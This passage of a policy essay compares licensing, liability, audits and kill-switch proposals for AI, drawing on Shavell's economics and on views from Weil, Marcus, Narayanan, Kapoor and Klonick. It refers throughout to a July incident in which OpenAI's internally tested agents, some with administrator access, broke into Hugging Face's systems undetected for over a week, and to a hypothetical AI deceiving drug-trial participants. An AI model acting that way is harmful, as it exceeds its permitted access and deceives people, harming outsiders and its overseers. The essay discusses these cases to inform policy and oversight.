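The study can't show how common any of these views are, because it had only 22 participants, whom the organizers chose because they disagreed. It also didn't include a group that doubted AI's capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, now has a larger panel of experts that comes closer to being such a group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts in 2025 fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially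 help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, so the experts seem to have been too cautious on this question.

The same panel has since answered questions on both halves of the one-package claim. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) collects new forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers how likely AI is to directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, and how likely a smaller AI disaster is. Comparing each panelist's answers across the two papers would test the statistical reading much better than Field's survey can. If those who expect slow progress gave much lower odds for the huge disaster but similar odds for the smaller one, the one-package claim would be roughly right about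 the worst outcomes and wrong about the rest.

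## Why do capability skeptics disagree about licensing and liability?

Gary Marcus, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor all think AI companies exaggerate what their systems can do, and all three want governments to address the risks. But they disagree about licensing. In May 2023 Marcus asked the US Senate for an agency that would review AI systems before release. The next month Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay arguing that licensing would not work and might make AI more dangerous. Kate Klonick, who blamed the Hugging Face break-in on corner-cutting, would rather rely on inspections and lawsuits.

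Part of their disagreement is over whether to control a danger with rules before anyone gets hurt or with payment afterwards, an old question in law and economics. Licensing requires developers to get official permission before they build or release a system, while liability makes them pay or face punishment if their system causes harm.

### When payment after the harm is not enough

An airline must satisfy safety rules before it may fly, while a homeowner whose tree falls on a neighbor's car just pays for the damage. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, explained such differences by four factors. The first is who knows more about the danger. If a firm understands its own risks better than an official would, it makes sense to let the firm choose its precautions and pay for the damage if they fail. The second and third are whether the firm could afford the damage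 and whether the victims would sue. Liability works badly if the firm could not pay, or if the victims would probably never sue, perhaps because they cannot tell who harmed them. The fourth is administrative cost, which favors liability because courts have work to do only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit safe firms too.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the argument into mathematical form. A firm that cares only about money chooses the amount of care that makes this sum as small as possible:

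cost of care + chance of an accident × chance of a lawsuit × (the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller)

The best level of care for society minimizes the cost of care plus the chance of an accident times the total harm. The firm's own expected costs equal that sum only if victims always sue and the firm can always pay in full.

Suppose an AI developer has assets of $50 billion, and its system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the firm cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected payment is only $50 million a year, even if a lawsuit is certain. A safety measure that cost $100 million a year and halved the chance of disaster would save society an average of $500 million a year but save the firm only $25 million, so the firm would not buy it. If the victims had only an even chance of tracing the harm to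 the firm, the measure would be worth $12.5 million a year to it.

The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in Noema that the firm also has no financial reason to care whether the disaster costs $1 trillion or $10 trillion. The problem is less severe for a company such as Alphabet, whose shares are worth trillions of dollars, than for a startup.

This example does not depend on how intelligent the AI is. An unreliable agent that cut off a region's electricity in midwinter could bankrupt its developer, just as a superintelligence could.

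Rules set in advance have a different weakness. In Shavell's model, the regulator has to set one standard for all firms without knowing how dangerous each one is. If half the firms could cause $1 billion of harm and the other half $9 billion, the best single standard is the one that would suit a firm that could cause $5 billion. The safer firms then spend too much on care and the more dangerous ones too little. Shavell therefore thinks it is often best to combine rules with liability. The standard can then be looser, because the more dangerous firms will take more care than it requires to avoid paying damages. But if a firm's assets are small enough compared with the harm, liability adds nothing to the standard. So liability should work well for a deleted database but badly for an accident that kills thousands of people.

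### Charging companies for near misses

Weil has tried to make liability work despite this problem. He takes seriously the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction, so he is not a capability skeptic. In the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate.

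Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making companies pay for the risk of an AI catastrophe before one happens. He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug and deceives people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that using such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would have the company pay that too, as punitive damages of $20 million to each participant.

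How well this works depends on how often smaller accidents happen. The developer with $50 billion should face an expected cost of about $1 billion a year. If a smaller, related accident happened once every ten years, courts could charge $10 billion each time, which the firm could pay. If one happened only once a century, they would have to charge $100 billion, twice what the firm owns. Weil concedes that his method works poorly if these smaller accidents are unlikely. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also agrees that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much about large ones. To discourage this, he would set the highest damages for small accidents whose prevention also makes a catastrophe less likely.

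American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike punitive awards that are many times larger than the ordinary damages. In the drug example, the punitive damages are 200 times larger. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

The jury would also have to decide that the chance of catastrophe was 0.2%. If the company's experts persuaded it that the chance was 0.002%, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $20 million. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how the system failed. That is true, but a regulator who demands better monitoring needs only a rough idea of the danger, whereas a jury has to turn its estimate into a sum of money. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the exercise. In their original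 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nobody can calculate such probabilities, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model.

Weil would also make developers buy insurance, with the required amount rising as their models gained dangerous abilities. A developer that could neither convince an insurer to cover it nor raise enough money to insure itself could not deploy its system. This requirement gives insurers, who are more cautious, a say in deployment, and it makes the developer pay from the first day. It also resembles licensing, with the insurer issuing the license, and Weil admits that it is a hybrid. But insurers can go bankrupt too, so insurance raises the limit on what victims can collect without removing it.

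Weil would combine both measures with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Harvard College (2026) lists the same three elements in its announcement of a talk he gave in February. His best argument for strict liability is that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. A company that only has to show reasonable care will follow the established precautions, while one that has to pay for any harm it causes has a reason to look for better ones.

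Weil acknowledges that liability would be hard to enforce against foreign developers and cannot cover some indirect effects of releasing a model for anyone to download. For example, if Chinese companies learned from an open model made by Meta, and OpenAI then became careless rushing to stay ahead, no court would make Meta pay for OpenAI's accident. He suggests that open models may need direct regulation.

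### From an FDA for AI to standards that change

According to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing*, Marcus called for an agency that could review AI systems before release, check how they worked in practice and recall flawed ones. He compared the pre-release review to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of medicines.

The following month, Marcus (2023) gave senators more detail in *Replies to Senate Queries*. A company that wanted to deploy a system widely would have to present a safety case, an argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Outside experts would examine it and could demand more data or further safeguards. Small research deployments might need only registration. Marcus used "licensing" mainly to mean something like a car's number plate, which would let investigators trace harm to the system that caused it. He also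 wanted a new liability framework to cover harm that companies cause indirectly, for instance when criminals use their tools to run large numbers of bots.

Senator Josh Hawley objected at the hearing that agencies usually end up serving the industries they are supposed to control, and he asked why not simply let people sue. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take ten years or more and that existing law has gaps.

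By May 2026, Marcus was more doubtful about general approval. In *The U.S. has 1,200 AI bills and no good test*, Sonnenfeld, Marcus and Henriques (2026) first ask whether existing law would already deal with a harm if a bill said "software" instead of "AI". They then argue that mandatory approval of frontier models is poor policy because most harm comes from how people deploy a model, not from the decision to release it. They add that users could switch to open models, that no federal agency has the skill to do the testing, and that the cost would protect the four or five companies that can afford it. They would accept a narrower version that tested whether models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

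The article mentions that the White House was considering an FDA-like system, an idea Marcus had proposed to the Senate in 2023. He had therefore co-written a critique of something close to his own proposal. The article may be a compromise with his two co-authors, and it accepts that someone might design a better version of general approval. Still, its objections are nearly the same as those Narayanan and Kapoor had raised three years earlier.

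The July break-in exposed another gap in review before release. Nearly all the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so an FDA for AI products might never have reviewed it. In his August interview with Brangham and Norris, Marcus took the finance industry as his example instead, where firms have to follow best practices that change over time. For AI companies, these practices would now include monitoring agents and using the best available sandboxes. A company that ignored them and caused harm would face criminal liability.

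Criminal liability partly avoids the problem in Shavell's model, because a bankrupt company's managers can still go to prison. But managers will take precautions only against dangers they know about, so it makes sense to tell them in advance what is expected, as Marcus proposes. Keeping the standards current would be harder and would need expertise that he and his co-authors said no federal agency has.

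In September, in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) criticized investors on the "technolibertarian right" who support liability and then use it as an argument against regulation. He pointed out that aviation has and needs both. Shavell's model also supports using both for firms that can pay for a good part of the harm they might do. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in October Marcus called self-regulation and the White House's safety framework insufficient.

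### Why Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2023 essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, starts with the problem of enforcement. Malicious developers would ignore a licensing rule, so the government would have to find them, probably by watching the data centers where developers train models. Finding them gets harder as training gets cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition model of a given quality fell by a factor of 44. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $2.3 million in seven years, and far more people could afford it. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Falcon, one of the best open language models of 2023, had cost less than $1 million to train.

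They concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most. In their May 2026 reply to Derek Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they put the gap between the best models and widely available ones at a few months. The NCSC forecasts that open models will have hacking abilities like those of the newest models during 2027, which suggests a delay that is still short, up to about a year. Nuclear nonproliferation, by contrast, has slowed the spread of weapons because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Even so, slowing the spread took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force.

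A shorter delay strengthens Narayanan and Kapoor's case against licensing, but it also makes their alternative harder to carry out because hospitals and power companies have less time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a few months can be useful. They say that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders a head start.

Their other main objection is that licensing concentrates power. Only a few companies could meet the requirements, and thousands of applications would then depend on those companies' models, so a single flaw could affect all of them at once. The companies would also gain political influence. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an agency to license powerful AI in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor saw such lobbying as a form of regulatory capture.

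A company can ask for a rule out of self-interest and still be right that the rule is needed. The argument about shared flaws is stronger, but its strength depends on how many companies would build leading models if licenses weren't required. If only five could afford the training, and licensing reduced that number to four, licensing would add little to existing concentration.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. A hospital with tested backups can recover from a cyberattack, a faulty update or a flood. A limit on American AI companies helps against none of these if the attacker uses a foreign model. They also argue that relying on a limit is brittle, because one leak or one cheaper training method could defeat it, and a country that had neglected its other defenses would then suffer more.

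Narayanan and Kapoor's essays give little attention to the cost of resilience. They count it as an advantage that AI companies do not have to pay, but then somebody else must, and the companies have too little incentive to reduce the risks they create. A tax on AI developers could help with the first problem. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest one to support journalism and the arts, and a government could just as well spend the money on hospitals' computer security.

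### What makes an intervention extraordinary?

Thompson had argued that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply lists three features of such action. The action restricts people because of harm that officials expect, rather than harm that has already happened. It restricts people who are not directly responsible, as when a rule against misuse applies to the company that made a tool. It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency order. An intervention can be extraordinary without all three features, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

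An FDA for AI that Congress created would have the first two marks but not the third. Klonick reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public, a case that seems to have all three marks.

Narayanan and Kapoor fear that such powers would keep growing, since the next model would always be more capable than the last. They point to the American government's attempt in the 1990s to restrict encryption software, which included criminally investigating a programmer who had published some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid those limits, and encryption later made online banking possible. The case is a useful warning, but it isn't a close parallel to a model that helps with weapons, because encryption mainly protects its users, while help with weapons would be valuable to an attacker.

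They also object on principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they think the belief that AI is heading for catastrophe is one of these. If governments applied this principle strictly, it would rule out a great deal of regulation, since reasonable people have also disagreed about the dangers of many chemicals and medicines.

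They accept many measures. They support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI, audits, reports of harmful incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and for independent researchers who test models. They want public money for research on AI's risks, early warning systems and more technical experts in government. They call voluntary safety tests before release a mild intervention and export controls on chips a modest one, though they doubt that the controls prevent attackers from getting dangerous abilities.

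They would also encourage open models and competition among developers, and have several regulators instead of one. They recommend some caution, because such policies might make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever appeared.

### Klonick's door

The three marks count much less against rules for companies' own tests. OpenAI's agents caused actual harm in July, so a rule about how OpenAI isolates its agents would not be speculative, and it would apply to the company whose agents caused the harm.

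Klonick proposes mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain and test their models, liability for harm to outsiders, and security standards for internal hacking tests. Most existing and proposed AI rules, Klonick notes, do not cover the systems that companies use only internally, which is where the break-in began. People can support these proposals without thinking that AI is about to go rogue.

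Klonick contrasts it with the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced the day after OpenAI's announcement. The bill would make large AI companies build ways to shut down or slow their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Klonick objects that a kill switch is a remedy for an overpowering machine, and worries that a badly chosen rule will be hard to replace, just as websites still show cookie notices that do little good.

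A kill switch would not have helped in July until someone at OpenAI realized that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, which took more than a week. But Klonick draws the contrast too sharply. A negligent company needs a way to stop its agents as much as an unlucky one does, and the bill would also require companies to report safety incidents, as Klonick wants.

### Why estimates of AI's power do not settle the matter

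In these cases, you could not predict which policy someone preferred from how powerful they expected AI to become. At the 2023 hearing, Marcus and Altman both asked for an agency with power over AI companies, although Marcus thought AI badly overrated and Altman was building what he expected to become superhuman AI. Weil worries about extinction but would put courts ahead of regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence is an incoherent idea and oppose the licensing that Altman wanted.

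How fast dangerous abilities spread matters more. Suppose that a new model can help criminals attack hospitals, and that the hospitals need two years to strengthen their defenses. If licensing keeps the ability from criminals for three years, the hospitals finish in time, but if it does so for only three months, they are still exposed for 21 months. The model is equally powerful in both cases, but licensing is very valuable in the first and might not be worth its costs in the second.

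Skeptics' preference for licensing or liability also depends on the harm they have in mind. A company can pay for a deleted database or a week of lost sales, so someone who mainly expects accidents like these can reasonably rely on lawsuits. Marcus fears that unreliable AI could help start a war that kills millions, and nobody can compensate for that. As in Shavell's model, the choice depends on the size of the harm compared with the firm's assets, and neither is determined by whether the system is intelligent.

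People also disagree about whether to trust regulators. In 2023 Marcus hoped for an agency as competent as the FDA, while Hawley expected the industry to capture it. Narayanan and Kapoor share Hawley's worry, but their plan needs a capable government too. Congress would have to fund it, and several agencies would have to cooperate and help hospitals, schools and power companies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is not good at this, and they suspect that its weakness is one reason people turn to licensing, which a president can order alone. Someone who distrusts the government might conclude that a single agency with a narrow job is more realistic than their plan.

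Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about concentrated power than Marcus seemed to in 2023, although the article he co-wrote in 2026 repeats the concern. Someone who thinks the worst likely outcome is a few companies controlling a technology everyone depends on will see a policy that favors those companies as dangerous, even if it prevents some attacks. A person who mainly fears a biological attack may accept a less competitive market to prevent one.

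Narayanan and Kapoor write that if future AI were a superintelligence, limiting who can build it would be appealing and possibly necessary. A skeptic who came to expect superintelligence would therefore have a strong reason to reconsider licensing. But disagreement about how powerful AI will become doesn't explain the differences between Marcus's standards for agents, Klonick's audits and the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor want, since all of these deal with systems that already exist.

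### Whose view are the new rules closest to?

By late 2026, American states were trying several of these ideas. The Paypers described the California and New York laws in November, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law in July. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined federal legislation in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

| Rule, proposal or lawsuit | Main content | Closest view |
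|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, a new oversight office | Narayanan and Kapoor, with a step toward Marcus |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 | Klonick |
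| Amodei's proposals | Mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training | Marcus in 2023 |
| California's suit against OpenAI | A claim that inadequate safeguards led to the July break-in | Klonick and Marcus on liability |

SB 53 lacks the features that Narayanan and Kapoor dislike most, because developers don't need permission to release a model. Sonnenfeld and colleagues think its strongest part is CalCompute, a plan for shared public computing power, because it would help smaller firms compete. They criticize the law for putting nearly all the duties on developers, because they think catastrophic harm arises mainly when others deploy the models. The break-in two months later was a counterexample, since it started inside a developer's own tests.

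New York's law is similar, but its oversight office can write new rules. If the office hires people who understand AI and uses that power, the law will be closer to Marcus's evolving standards. The fines are unlikely to have much effect by themselves, because the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.002% of the assets of the developer in the worked example.

Illinois has adopted the audit part of Klonick's agenda. How much the audits help prevent a repeat of what happened in July will depend on whether auditors examine how a company isolates its unreleased models or mostly read its published policies.

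Amodei's plan goes further than Marcus's 2023 proposal because it would let the government stop a model during training as well as before release. It also includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. By Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, the plan would be an extraordinary intervention even if Congress passed it, since it is precautionary and would also restrict companies that had done no harm. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", the same charge Narayanan and Kapoor made against licensing in 2023. Amodei expects AI to become extremely powerful, so he and Marcus support similar rules despite their opposite forecasts.

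California's suit, which the Los Angeles Times reported in November, claims that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. California is alleging carelessness, which a court would not need to examine under Weil's strict liability. Weil's punitive damages are meant for cases like this one, because the July attack did little measurable damage and a penalty based on Hugging Face's losses alone would barely affect OpenAI. A court that followed Weil would also have to estimate how likely about 700 agents, some with administrator access to another company's computers, were to do something far worse.
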